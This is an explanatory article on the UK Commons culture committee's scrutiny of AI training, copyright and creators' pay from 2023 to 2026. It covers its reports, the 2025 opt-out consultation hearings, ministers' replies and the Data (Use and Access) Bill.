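# The Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee under Caroline Dinenage on AI, copyright and creators' pay

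## The committee's first positions on AI and creators' pay, 2023 to 2024

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee is a cross-party group of MPs in the House of Commons that examines the spending, administration and policy of one government department. Since 2023, chaired by the Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage, it has pressed successive British governments on whether companies that build AI models may train them on copies of books, songs, films and pictures without asking or paying the rights holders. During training, a model processes very large amounts of existing material and picks up patterns that it later uses to generate text, images or music. The committee took the name Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2026, after a reorganisation of government departments. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a separate body, held its own inquiry into the same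 question.

A select committee can gather written evidence, call witnesses, question ministers in public and publish recommendations. It cannot change the law or make ministers follow its recommendations. But ministers have to respond, by convention within two months, which puts their reasons on the record.

Dinenage, a former minister for digital and culture, was elected chair in May 2023. Three months earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved digital policy into it from the culture department, which took digital policy out of the committee's formal remit. The committee announced that it would keep an interest in technology where it affected the sectors it still covered, including the use of AI in the creative industries. It therefore often addressed DSIT, a department it was not responsible for scrutinising.

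### The law, and the exception that ministers proposed in 2022

Copyright lets the owner of a work control who may copy it. Training a model normally involves copying, because the developer has to collect and store the works before software can analyse them. Lawyers call this analysis text and data mining (TDM). Under UK law, the copying infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or an exception applies. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has contained an exception for TDM since 2014, but it covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a model for sale cannot rely on it.

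The Act also applies only to acts done in the United Kingdom. If a developer copies a British novel onto servers in California, American law governs the copying. Developers can therefore avoid a strict British rule by training elsewhere, a possibility that has concerned ministers from the start.

The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency for copyright and patents, asked for views on AI in 2020 and consulted on specific options from October 2021. In June 2022 it announced that it would introduce a copyright exception allowing text and data mining (TDM) for any purpose, including commercial training. Developers had complained that licences were costly and hard to obtain when a work or dataset had many owners. The IPO also gave weight to the argument that investment would go to more permissive countries, and cited the European Union, Japan, Singapore and the United States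 as places with their own exceptions. Rights holders had already objected in the 2020 round that a commercial exception would tip the balance against creators. After the announcement, Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, then chief executive of the trade body UK Music, called the plan a "green light to music laundering", meaning that a company could copy songs it did not own, train a model on them and legally sell the result.

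Ministers gave way within eight months. At the end of January 2023, Julia Lopez, a culture minister, told the committee that the strength of feeling had probably surprised the Intellectual Property Office. She said she was fairly confident the more permissive options would go no further. The next day George Freeman, a minister in the business department, confirmed in a Commons debate that the government did not want to proceed with the original proposals.

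### *Connected tech*, August 2023

By the time the committee reported its opposition to the plan, the government was already backing away from it. *Connected tech* (2023), published on 30 August, was the second of two reports from the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's inquiry into internet-connected devices. The inquiry opened in May 2022, a month before the Intellectual Property Office announced its copyright exception. It drew over sixty written submissions and held six evidence sessions, all before Dinenage became chair. Members also visited South Korea and the ABBA Voyage concert in London.

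This evidence is a respectable base for a report on smart speakers and virtual reality, but a thinner one for a position on copyright and AI. The report quotes three witnesses from outside government on the effects of a broad exception. Svana Gisla, the producer of ABBA Voyage, called the idea "terrible" because artists who already struggle to survive would also have to compete with computers. The artist Yiyun Kang disliked it too, but expected most countries to adopt something similar and thought the real argument would be over boundaries. Matthew Cole of the Fairwork Project, which studies working conditions, said the harm came from large corporations mining art for profit without sharing the proceeds, and that a public library or film archive might be different. The report took the case for developers largely from the IPO's consultation paper.

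The committee argued that a broad copyright exception risked treating arts and culture as mere "inputs" to AI development. Under such an exception, a developer could use a song like any other data, and the songwriter could neither refuse nor charge for its use. The committee considered that existing law already struck an appropriate balance, since researchers could freely mine works for data for non-commercial purposes and everyone else could buy a licence.

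The committee's main recommendation was that the government should not pursue a broad copyright exception, and should say clearly that using copyright works in AI requires a licence. The committee accepted that small developers might find licences hard to get, and asked ministers to review how licensing schemes for technical material could work and what deals might be possible with rights management bodies. It also repeated its demand from earlier work on music streaming that creators be well rewarded under the copyright regime.

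On trust, the committee also asked ministers to consider how creators could find out whether developers had used their work wrongfully and what redress they would have, and to report on the whole subject by the end of 2023. It separately recommended better protection against the misuse of performers' likenesses, beginning with ratification of the Beijing Treaty, an international agreement on performers' rights in film and television. The committee supported the government's plan to leave AI regulation in general to existing sector regulators, but asked for a plan to train and fund those with little technical expertise, and for a coordinating unit in Whitehall that would publish regular reports.

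The government's reply reached the committee on 20 December 2023, nearly four months after the report, with an apology for the delay from Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister. The committee published it in January as *Connected tech* (2024). The government agreed with the MPs that copying of protected works by AI infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception permits it. It said it was "not proceeding with its original proposal" for a broad exception. That wording left room for a narrower exception, and in December 2024 a new government opened a consultation on one.

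Other parts of the reply were less direct. Ministers pointed to a code of practice on copyright and AI, which a working group of AI firms, creators, performers and rights holders was then drafting, and promised the outcome for early 2024. They did not take up the review of licensing for small developers. On transparency and redress, they described their funding for the creative industries, including a £100 million programme to help businesses adopt AI, and referred again to the code. They said they had set up a central function to assess AI risks and were adding one for coordination, with details to follow.

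The government was franker about likenesses in its reply. It said it would ratify the Beijing Treaty, which it expected to take effect in the second half of 2024. Performers would gain the right to be credited and to object to distortions that damaged their reputation. The government pointed out that the treaty contains nothing specific on AI deepfakes, and said the IPO would look into the case for stronger protection.

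Most of the committee's answer therefore depended on the code, but in February 2024 the effort collapsed because the working group could not agree on one. The government announced a further period of engagement led by ministers from DSIT and the culture department. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Creator remuneration* (2024) called the failure "not unexpected", given how far apart the parties stood. *"Fundamental reform of music streaming" must come soon, say MPs* (2024), from the music trade publication CMU, reported that the copyright industries insist that training on existing content needs permission, while many AI companies disagree. A voluntary code was poorly suited to settling this dispute, since one side would have had to give up its legal position to sign.

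### *Creator remuneration*, April 2024

The committee had meanwhile begun an inquiry into what creators earn. It opened on 4 September 2023 and its report followed on 10 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Creator remuneration* page. The committee held two public hearings, the second mostly about music.

At the first evidence session, recorded in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the actor John Hollingworth said he had asked the 33 people from his year at drama school whether they had work booked for the next three months, and four did. He told the MPs that he was not wealthy, although he had done 56 film and television jobs in 15 years. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society cited research that visual artists earn an average of £2.60 an hour when they work in publicly funded institutions. Andy Harrower of Directors UK said directors normally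 get no royalties from programmes they make for streaming services, because they sign their copyright over to the production company, for nothing or for a buyout, before anyone knows whether the programme will succeed.

Witnesses raised AI as one of several pressures. Hollingworth said that synthetic voices were already taking voiceover work, and that cameras had scanned the whole cast of one film to build a digital army. He did not know what would happen to the scans. He said he would not mind having a digital double if he was paid properly for it. Selhi had heard from artists whose usual clients now preferred to generate pictures with AI. Harrower asked the MPs for no copyright exception when AI systems take in content.

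The report found that many skilled and successful creators were holding several jobs, relying on their families or leaving the profession. The committee blamed short-term contracts, precarious funding and technological change. It also described a persistent decline in royalties, which digital distribution pays at lower rates or not at all. According to Music Week, about 55% of music streaming revenue goes to the owners of recordings and 15% to the publishing side, which includes songwriters. The committee wanted ministers to consult on a better rate for publishing.

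Surveys from about the same time also found low pay. The research centre CREATe put the median self-employed income of full-time and other "primary occupation" visual artists at £12,500 a year, against £34,963 for the median UK worker. For performers, BECS's *Report on Actors' Earnings Survey 2024* gives a median of £17,500 from performing. Collecting societies, non-profit bodies that license works and distribute the fees for their members, paid for the first survey and published the second, and they have an interest in the remedies the committee later proposed. The figures also provide little evidence about AI as a cause of low pay. Witnesses traced the causes back decades, and the concern about AI was that it would take away part of the income that remained.

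The report's recommendation on AI went further than the committee's 2023 recommendation, which had defended the existing law. The committee now argued that the status quo "simply favours AI developers", because creators believed that developers were already using their work without a licence and saw no practical way to stop them. If the creators were right, prolonging the talks would harm only them. The government had once suggested that it might legislate if the code failed, but the MPs noted that it had since given no sign of doing so. They asked for proper mechanisms for creators to enforce their consent and receive fair compensation, measurable objectives for the new talks, and a definitive deadline after which ministers would legislate to break the deadlock. They left the date and the content of any law to the government.

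The BPI, the record labels' trade body, agreed with the committee on AI but on little else. Its chief executive, Jo Twist, called the use of copyright work without permission or transparency the most significant issue facing the creative industries, but warned that the proposals on streaming risked limiting investment in new artists.

### The private copying scheme

The most concrete proposal in the April 2024 report concerned payment for private copying, not AI training. Many countries let people make personal copies of songs or films they have acquired, and creators receive a payment in return. Screen Daily puts the number of countries with such payments at 45. The UK introduced the permission in 2014 without the payment, but the regulations were quashed after a judicial review, so it has neither.

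British collecting societies had designed a domestic version, the Smart Fund. Manufacturers would pay a small fraction of the value of each device they sell that can store or copy content. An independent body would set the rates. Selhi suggested the Copyright Tribunal and cited France, where a commission appointed by the culture minister sets them. The collecting societies would divide the money among creators and performers using their existing licensing data and systems. Some of it could go to community projects. Selhi told the committee that in Germany and France, 10 to 15% of the proceeds supports arts and culture.

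Supporters estimate the yield at £250–300 million a year. That looks ambitious compared with the 2018 figures that Mishcon de Reya cite from the report: €286 million in Germany (which has a larger population than the UK), €239 million in France and €110 million in Italy.

A second reason to act, and the pressing one for performers like Hollingworth, was the risk to payments from abroad. British creators receive money from foreign schemes, but according to Wiggin's *Creator Remuneration*, a law firm summary, the law in many EU countries forbids collecting societies from paying counterparts in a country without a statutory scheme. Hollingworth's payments from these schemes, worth £2,000 or £3,000, had begun to shrink. The committee therefore asked for a statutory scheme within twelve months that would at least protect the money from abroad.

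Selhi answered the objection that buyers would end up paying by citing a study of device prices over ten years, which the societies had carried out themselves. It found no inflationary effect in countries with a levy, and in one country where the charge fell almost to zero, shops did not pass on the saving. If prices do not rise, manufacturers bear the cost, which may explain why, by Selhi's account, the trade body techUK had not answered the societies' approaches. Hollingworth thought that people would accept £2 or £3 on a phone or a television. The rate now proposed is 1 to 3% of sale value, according to EconoTimes' *UK Collecting Society Leaders Urge Device Fund as Government Seeks More Evidence*. That would be £6 to £18 on a £600 phone.

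A general election in July 2024 brought in a Labour government, and Dinenage returned as chair. The government's reply to the April report appeared on 1 November 2024. The committee's notice, carried in Wired-Gov's *Creator remuneration* (2024), recorded that the government did not commit to the scheme. The blogger David Adler reported that the government preferred industry-led solutions and reserved the right to consider other measures.

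Nearly two years later the position had hardly changed. In September 2026 Dinenage told the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), in an interview published as *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*, that ministers had not ruled out a fund. They had told the committee that streaming may have reduced private copying, and that they wanted more research on what users now do. This is a fair point, since a levy on copying is hard to justify if people have stopped copying. Selhi had answered a similar point in 2023 by saying that these schemes adapt to new technology: they began with blank media in the 1960s, France had extended its levy to refurbished phones, and other countries were looking at cloud storage. In a letter to *The Guardian* on 25 October 2026, four leaders of collecting societies were still urging the government to adopt the fund.

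### From commissioner to champions

The April 2024 report also called for a Freelancers' Commissioner with "appropriate powers and cross-departmental oversight". About 28% of the creative workforce is self-employed, twice the share in the wider economy, according to Creative PEC's *Creative Freelancers Policy Brief* (2026). Richard Combes of ALCS had told the committee that pandemic support had missed many freelancers, and that tax, benefits and apprenticeships are all designed around a steady salary. A commissioner would give freelancers one point of contact. Selhi cited the Smart Fund as an example of the problem, because its promoters had been sent from one department to another.

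The government did act on this, but slowly and in a weaker form than the committee wanted. It announced a Freelance Champion in June 2025 and filled the post on 1 September 2026 with two freelancers, Leila D'Aronville and Lizzie Crump. ALCS's *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026) welcomed them, and cited a 38.2% real-terms fall since 2018 in the median earnings of self-employed authors whose main occupation is writing. Dinenage told ALCS that the champions would support the industry's response to the Good Work Review, a government-sponsored study of working conditions in the creative industries, and would sit on a joint forum of industry and government. She urged them to use their access to decision-makers, which is much less than the powers across departments that her committee had asked for. Creative PEC suggested a modest first task for them, coordinating better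 data, because Britain has no coherent definition of a freelancer and has difficulty recording who is one.

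## The joint hearing and the joint response to the consultation, December 2024 to March 2025

The new Labour government opened its own consultation on AI and copyright on 17 December 2024. The Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a joint paper with DSIT and the culture department, invited responses until 25 February 2025. Ministers wanted rights holders to have control over their works, developers to have access to training material, and both to have more transparency. They had concluded that existing law did not achieve this, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* lists the four options in the consultation:

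- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad exception for data mining, much like the 2022 proposal that the previous government withdrew.
- Option 3: create an exception for data mining from which rights holders can opt out, together with transparency measures.

Ministers preferred option 3. According to the law firm TLT, the exception would cover mining for any purpose, including commercial training, if the developer had lawful access to a work and the rights holder had not reserved the rights in it. Lawful access would include access to works on the internet, so a developer could copy a song that a musician had posted online unless the musician had opted out. The European Union already had a similar rule. Keller (2025) defended it as a "sensible balance" in *Response Submitted to Consultation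 on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, on behalf of the Open Future Foundation.

When the Conservative MP John Whittingdale asked for a promise to legislate on transparency whatever happened to copyright, Chris Bryant, a minister in both departments, replied that the proposals, including the exception and the transparency measures, were a package. Bryant also told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in late January that ministers would not go ahead if nobody could find a technical solution for opting out. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association told Pinsent Masons that the measures were "entirely untested and unevidenced" and that no country had a watertight process for reserving rights.

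### The hearing of 4 February 2025

The committee examined the plan with the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinises DSIT. The science committee's chair, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, led the questioning of three witnesses from technology companies and start-ups. Dinenage then led the questioning of a panel of rights holders.

The MPs had also invited Google and OpenAI, the companies whose training practices were most in dispute. Both declined, saying the consultation was still open. The committees did not press them, but Meyer (2025), in *U.K. lawmakers back artists' protest against government plans*, reported that the chairs later called the refusal "disappointing" and the stance "all too familiar". Both companies responded to the consultation in writing. According to Piracy Monitor's *Should the UK open copyrighted works to unlicensed data mining*, Google supported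 an exception for any purpose with rights reservation, while OpenAI stressed the economic value of access to data and objected to transparency obligations.

### The start-ups' case for a broad exception

Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which speaks for about 4,000 young companies and their investors, made the case for developers and supported option 2. Ali told the MPs that founders compare countries when choosing where to build a company, and that the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel all had more permissive rules. Ali said an opt-out would add costs that those countries did not impose, because developers would have to keep checking whether rights holders had changed their minds. Small companies might not be able to pay these costs, though large ones could.

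Ali also argued that training is a kind of learning. Students may read widely but may not plagiarise, and Ali said the law should likewise act against a model's output if it looks like a copy. The songwriter would then have a claim only if the output imitated the song. When asked how creators would protect their incomes under option 2, Ali said that the permissive countries also had thriving creative industries.

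Two points weakened the comparison with other countries. Dinenage pointed out that American courts had not settled whether "fair use", the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, covers AI training. Matt Rogerson, the Financial Times's director of global public policy, added on the second panel that Japan's exception does not apply if the resulting model competes with the original material. He also questioned why start-ups wanted a blanket exception. Large technology companies from anywhere in the world could also use it, so the government could not use access to British content to favour firms that employ people and pay taxes in Britain.

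Ali's point about cost is harder to dismiss. James Smith, the chief executive of Human Native AI, belonged to the Startup Coalition but was trying to make licensing work. His company, then nine or ten months old, ran a marketplace where AI developers could buy data from rights holders. He said licensing was slow without an intermediary, because a developer that wanted a package of British news had to negotiate with each publisher separately, sign a different contract each time and build a different technical connection to extract the articles.

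The seller often did not hold all the rights either. The maker of a television programme might need agreement from the writers, the producers, the people on screen, the owners of the background music and perhaps even the brand of a drink on a table. Smith said that nobody had written AI training rights into a contract until about 18 months earlier. He suggested that the law should let a rights holder license material after making its best efforts to contact everyone involved, as some regimes already do when a copyright owner has died or nobody can find them. That would make licences easier to buy, but some performers and writers would have their work licensed without their agreement.

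Smith thought that the "original sin" had already happened, because developers had trained their models on most of the open internet. He expected that they would now compete for material that was not freely available, and that the best models would come from companies that paid for it. One of his customers was a very small British start-up that licensed data to improve its models. This shows that not every start-up needs an exception, though one customer does not prove that start-ups in general can afford licences.

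### How an opt-out would work

The best-known way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that a website's owner uses to ask automated programs, known as crawlers, to stay away from some or all of the site's pages. It is simple and already exists, but it doesn't cover copies of the same work on other sites. A photographer who sells a picture to a magazine depends on the magazine's settings, and on those of anyone who reposts the picture.

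Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt. Rogerson told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the AI search company Perplexity had until recently promised in its terms to respect the file, while reserving the right to visit pages and summarise them for users. An AI company that works with publishers had found about 1,000 bots taking material from 3,000 publishers, an average of 15 per publisher. A successor to robots.txt was in development, but Rogerson expected it to take another two or three years, and it would only let publishers state a preference.

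Sebastian Posth, the founder of the rights management company Liccium, described a method that attaches the opt-out to the work itself. It uses the International Standard Content Code, which experts from 29 countries developed over five years and which became an international standard in May 2024. The rights holder runs a public algorithm on a file, such as a recording or an e-book, to compute a short code from its content. They then link the code to a statement of what others may do with the work, sign the statement digitally so that others can check who made it, and publish both in a registry. A developer with a copy of the file can run the same algorithm, get the same code and look up the statement.

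The code does not have to be stored in the file, which is an advantage because rights information stored inside a picture or song often disappears when people share it online. A similar copy will still produce the same or a similar code. The rights holder can also update the statement at any time. Posth did not think that publishers and record labels in different countries would agree on one central registry, so he proposed a network of registries that all use the same codes.

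Liccium's method still relies on developers to look up the codes and obey what they find. The Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley said that everything he had heard depended on good faith, and asked how anyone would enforce it. Posth answered that if developers had to generate codes for everything they trained on, others could check whether they had respected the opt-outs. A credible opt-out therefore requires disclosure, because rights holders who cannot see the inputs cannot tell whether a developer has complied. Smith suggested adding statutory damages for infringement, which American law provides but he believed British law did not.

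Onwurah asked Posth whether the system could also work retrospectively. He said yes, but he described a way of adding or updating statements about works already in circulation, which would not remove a song from a model that had already been trained on it. Registering old works would also take labour. Smith knew of archives that went back centuries, and doubted that their owners would process them without a commercial reason.

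Onwurah then asked for a yes or no answer on whether it was technically possible to identify every piece of creative content that goes into a large language model. Ali said no, while Smith and Posth said yes. Their answers are weak evidence because none of them explained their reasoning at that point and all three had an interest in the answer. Ali represented companies that would have to pay for compliance, and Smith and Posth ran businesses that could sell compliance services to those companies.

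At the end of the panel, Onwurah summed up the same answers as a disagreement over whether a comprehensive opt-out was possible. That is a different question, because a developer could publish a full list of its training material and still ignore every opt-out. When the Labour MP Paul Waugh asked how soon robust opt-out tools could be ready, Smith and Posth, the two optimists, were more cautious. Smith said it depended on what the government required. Posth said the technology was at an early stage and that the European Commission had invited bids for a feasibility study only two weeks earlier.

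### The composer and the publishers

The composer Max Richter wanted an opt-in because, even with better tools, an opt-out would leave individual artists to police companies worth billions. He said he could not find out who had used his work, although AI music services could easily generate pieces that sounded "uncannily" like him. He also wanted payment to cover both the use of a work in training and whatever the model produced from it. That goes well beyond a one-off training fee, and nobody at the hearing explained how to measure one composer's share of a generated piece.

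Richter told the MPs that professional musicians in the UK earn £30,000 on average, and that over half earn £14,000 or less. He gave no source. If the figures are right, a small number of high earners pull up the average, and most musicians would have little to fall back on if AI took some of their work. Like the earlier surveys, the figures are little evidence of harm from AI, and Richter blamed streaming for upending the finances of music. But they weaken Ali's assurance that creative industries thrive under permissive rules, because an industry can grow while most of the people in it earn very little. Richter said he would not be "massively opposed" to opting into a licensing system that valued the work properly.

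Rogerson was more worried about what happens after training. When a user asks a question, an AI search product can fetch a news article and put its substance into the answer, a technique known as grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. The user then has no reason to visit the publisher's site. Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the Professional Publishers Association, which represents about 200 magazine publishers, said her members got most of their traffic from Google Search and made money from it through advertising, subscriptions and event tickets, all of which AI answers threatened.

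Smith saw grounding as an opportunity for news publishers, because models need current information and developers were already paying for some of it. The Financial Times, for example, had a contract letting OpenAI train on its journalism and display it in OpenAI's services. Rogerson complained about bargaining power. Publishers have to let Google and Microsoft copy their pages to appear in search results, and he said both companies then sold access to that index to AI developers without passing anything on to publishers. Merali's members feared that if they refused to let Google use their work for AI, they might also drop down its search rankings. If so, even an opt-out that worked perfectly could be too damaging for them to use.

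Merali suggested using a collecting society to deal with the cost of licensing. She cited Publishers' Licensing Services, which had distributed over £43 million to publishers in the past year for the reuse of their content in more than 40,000 businesses, schools and universities. She wanted such schemes to be voluntary, with big publishers free to make their own deals and smaller ones able to join together. Rogerson said that newspapers already had a similar body, but that AI companies avoided it because they did not want to pay.

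This partly answers the start-ups' objection, since a small developer could take out one licence instead of negotiating hundreds. But the £43 million came from existing kinds of reuse. It is evidence that the system for collecting and sharing fees works, but not of what an AI licence would cost or whether a start-up could afford it.

Rogerson also pointed out that the consultation lacked the option he wanted, keeping copyright law as it stood and adding transparency. He urged MPs to support Baroness Kidron's data bill amendments, which Ali had attacked for extending British copyright rules to training abroad. He asked for a more detailed impact assessment. He said a £400 billion figure for the benefits of AI came mainly from a ChatGPT calculation in a lobbying report for a technology company.

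### The joint letter of 25 February 2025

The two committees wrote to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, on the day the consultation closed. National newspapers had printed identical protest covers that morning, and 1,000 musicians had released an album of silent recordings.

The letter said the government should introduce practical measures on transparency "whatever its approach to copyright law", rather than as part of a package, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UK mulling changes to proposed 'opt-out' policy for AI amid growing pressure*. The committees based their recommendations on the principle that everyone should be paid fairly for creative work. They also argued that technology companies need copyright to protect software and databases, and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that OpenAI had accused of copying ChatGPT's outputs to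 train a rival model.

The committees were more cautious about the exception itself. They asked the government not to proceed with option 3 without a working technical solution that is accessible to all (Mann, 2025, *MPs respond to AI, copyright consultation*). They also wanted a full impact assessment for each option and robust mechanisms for compliance, enforcement and redress. Their letter included recommendations on how far British rules should apply to developers who train their models abroad.

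The two chairs held rather different views, but the condition on technology allowed them to sign the same letter. Onwurah said she was confident that technology could deliver a solution, and called the status quo "unsustainable". Dinenage opposed introducing an opt-out on the grounds that the technical measures to enforce it did not yet exist. That was also the letter's objection, and a good enough tool would meet it. But she went on to compare the plan to letting burglars into a house unless a large sign on the front door tells them not to steal. Better technology would not answer that objection, because creators would still have to opt out. Dinenage was in effect arguing for Richter's opt-in, which the letter did not demand.

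By then the government was reportedly looking for a compromise. *The Guardian* wrote that ministers might limit the exception to British developers, or exclude the creative industries from it by default while still applying it to newspapers and television. The second idea would have helped Richter but hurt Rogerson. DSIT told Meyer that it would decide nothing until it had a practical plan that met all its objectives.

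### The ministers' reply of 21 March 2025

Kyle and Nandy answered within four weeks, saying they had not yet decided on a policy and could not give a firm timetable. The consultation had drawn more than 11,500 responses, and it later emerged that only 3% of those submitted online supported option 3, while 88% supported option 1, according to the law firm Birketts' *Copyright and AI training UK government consultation*.

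Kyle and Nandy (2025) clearly met one demand. They wrote that the government would not legislate for an exception "unless and until" workable technology for reserving rights was in place. Bryant had already told the committee the same in January, but it was valuable to have this in writing. The ministers did not say who would judge whether a tool was workable, or whether an individual artist had to be able to use it, as the committees had asked.

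The ministers deferred the demand on transparency. Officials were planning working groups with both industries on transparency, technical solutions and standards, but the ministers did not promise in their reply to act on transparency if the exception did not go ahead. They also did not undertake to produce a full impact assessment of each option. Instead, they referred the committees to the options assessment published with the consultation, acknowledged that public evidence was limited, and said they had used the consultation to look for more.

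On training abroad, the ministers accepted the committees' aim, saying they wanted British rules to be "respected wherever training occurs", but they did not propose a way to achieve it. The part of the letter headed "Compliance, enforcement and redress" dealt only with opt-out technology and the timetable. It did not cover what a creator could do if a developer ignored an opt-out, or who would penalise the developer. The ministers also did not respond to the principle of fair remuneration. They offered creators "support for licensing", but did not say whether developers would have to pay.

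## The demand for licensing in every case and the data bill, April to June 2025

On 10 April, less than three weeks after ministers answered the joint letter, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee made a stronger demand, this time without the science committee. *British film and high-end television* (2025) asked the government to make AI developers license every copyrighted work before training on it. Most of the report's 35 recommendations concerned other subjects, such as tax reliefs, skills, cinemas and the work of the British Film Institute (BFI). The AI chapter, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, drew partly on written evidence from November 2023, because the inquiry had begun before the general election and restarted after it.

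### The film and television report

On 11 December 2024 the committee heard from three companies that use generative AI in film and television. Metaphysic had made Tom Hanks look 19 and then 85 in the film *Here*. Flawless changes actors' lip movements to match dialogue in another language. Deep Fusion Films had licensed the voice of the late chat-show host Michael Parkinson for *Virtually Parkinson*. Benjamin Field of Deep Fusion told the committee that his conversations with studios and networks always came back to whether a tool's developers had licensed their training data. Nick Lynes of Flawless said that using only "clean data" took more money and time but was "perfectly possible". Flawless had also built a product that records where data came from and whether performers consented.

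This is useful evidence against the start-ups' claim that they need an exception. But these companies sell to studios that own valuable copyrights and are wary of tools whose legal status is uncertain. A company building a general-purpose chatbot needs far more material, and its customers may not care where the material came from.

On the second panel, Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI companies that license their training data, called an opt-out "unfair and unworkable". Mathilde Pavis, a legal consultant, thought it would probably breach international treaties, under which an exception may not place an undue burden on rights holders. She said there was evidence that developers were not honouring opt-outs in the European Union. Both spoke six days before the government's consultation opened, so neither was commenting on its safeguards. Chris Bryant later told the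 committee that going "in the same direction" as other major economic blocs best served Britain's interests.

Newton-Rex suggested that the UK could attract AI companies with data centres, tax breaks, training and visas for researchers. He also argued that developers train on unlicensed creative work to replace the creative industries, and do not need it to cure cancer. That is too simple, because scientists now use general-purpose models trained partly on books and journalism.

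The committee concluded that an opt-out would damage Britain's reputation among investors in film and television. It asked the government to drop its preference for an opt-out and require licences instead, which was in effect option 1 in the consultation. The joint letter had opposed the exception only while no working opt-out technology existed, but under the April recommendation even a perfect opt-out tool would not justify one. The recommendation was closer to Dinenage's position in February than to Onwurah's.

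The recommendation was broader than the argument for it. Read literally, it would also make university researchers buy licences, although in 2023 the committee had wanted to leave them free to mine works for non-commercial purposes. In the chapter, the committee did not explain whether a developer training a model in California would need a British licence. The committee already believed that commercial developers need a licence, so a new duty to get one would add little unless creators could find out who had ignored it.

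Most of the evidence on jobs described what people feared. In an April 2022 survey by Equity, the performers' union, 65% of performers thought AI threatened employment in the performing arts, rising to 93% among audio artists. The survey predated the release of ChatGPT and did not measure lost income. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain worried that producers would pay writers less to polish scripts drafted by AI.

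The law protects recordings of a performance, but not an AI imitation of the performer's voice or face. Equity wanted the law to treat digital cloning as recording or copying, so that performers could use their existing rights to refuse it. Companies had also used contracts signed before AI tools existed to justify training on old performances. The committee asked the government to legislate against reading old contracts in this way. It asked the government only to review, within six months, how copyright and data protection law treat imitations. It also repeated its request that the government ratify the Beijing Treaty, as the previous government had promised to do, and wanted performers to have moral rights that they could not sign away.

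The committee also made two proposals about the industry's own use of AI. It wanted public money for a BFI "observatory" to share research on AI, along with a hub to demonstrate new tools. It also wanted a certification scheme for the ethical use of AI, which the government would make compulsory for British broadcasters and for productions claiming tax incentives and lottery funding.

The government replied on 3 July. Screen Daily reported that it was "looking afresh at the whole range of options" on copyright and expected transparency measures to be an important part of any future legislation. Ministers feared that a certification scheme could restrict innovation and make the tax incentives less attractive. They said they were considering rules on labelling AI outputs, but a label would show viewers only that a programme used AI, not whether the developer had paid for its training data.

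Dinenage told the Commons that day that the government had "rejected or ignored a raft of proposals" to protect creative artists, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. She asked whether the culture department thought the committee was wrong or lacked influence with the Treasury. Her complaint was fair on certification but less so on licensing, because Kyle had by then stopped defending the opt-out, after weeks of pressure over a bill that originally had nothing to do with copyright.

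### The data bill and Baroness Kidron's amendments

The previous government had drafted most of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with personal data, digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables. The bill was going through the House of Lords when the copyright consultation opened, so peers had a chance to change the law without waiting for ministers. One of them, the film-maker Baroness Kidron, used the bill to propose rules for AI developers.

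Her proposals changed as the bill went on. The earlier amendments, which Ali had criticised at the joint hearing, tried to extend British copyright rules to training abroad. In evidence on the bill, the record labels' body BPI (2025) pointed out that many models are not trained in the UK. It wanted developers to be liable if they broke British rules while training a model abroad and then brought it to the British market.

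The amendment that MPs debated in late May focused on disclosure. It would have given rights holders "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about the use of their works and how developers had accessed them. A songwriter who suspected a company of training on her songs would have had some evidence to take to a lawyer. By June, Kidron was asking for still less. Her new amendment would have required the government to report on training abroad and on enforcement, and then publish a draft bill on copyright and AI by a set date. It left developers' duties to later legislation.

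Both Houses must agree on the text of a bill, so this one went back and forth between them. The Lords defeated the government four times, and the Commons rejected each amendment. The technology sector supported the government. Its trade body, techUK, called the bill "fundamentally the wrong vehicle" for such a contested subject. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Open letter on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), signed by AI founders, investors and academics, urged Kyle to have the amendments rejected, arguing that they threatened the government's consultative approach.

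Bryant gave the government's reasons on 3 June, as recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He said half of the amendment was unnecessary because the government had already agreed to report on training abroad and enforcement, and the other half went against the principle that no Parliament can bind its successor. He asked who would decide whether the enforcement measures in the draft bill were good enough. He also thought setting the contents of a draft bill would undermine the consultation, and that a draft might slow down the real legislation.

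The constitutional point was not very strong, since a later Parliament could have repealed the duty. Dinenage answered that all legislation binds later governments to some extent, and that the amendment only asked ministers to have a plan. The point about delay was stronger, because MPs and peers would have examined the draft before the government introduced the bill itself. But Bryant could not promise a date for the government's own legislation either.

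A week later he warned that the whole bill would fail if the Lords insisted again. He said this would also endanger a decision the UK needed from the European Union on whether its data protection law was adequate. Kidron had already indicated that she would not block the bill a fifth time, and the Lords gave way on 11 June. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys noted that the final text left out her transparency requirement.

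The Act instead gave the government three tasks:

- Within six months of the bill becoming law, make a progress statement to Parliament.
- Within nine months, publish an economic impact assessment of the options in the consultation.
- Within the same nine months, publish a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI.

Hansard records that the report had to cover transparency, technical solutions, access to data and licensing. In June the government added enforcement and AI training abroad, and cut the deadline from twelve months to nine. The deadline became 18 March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*.

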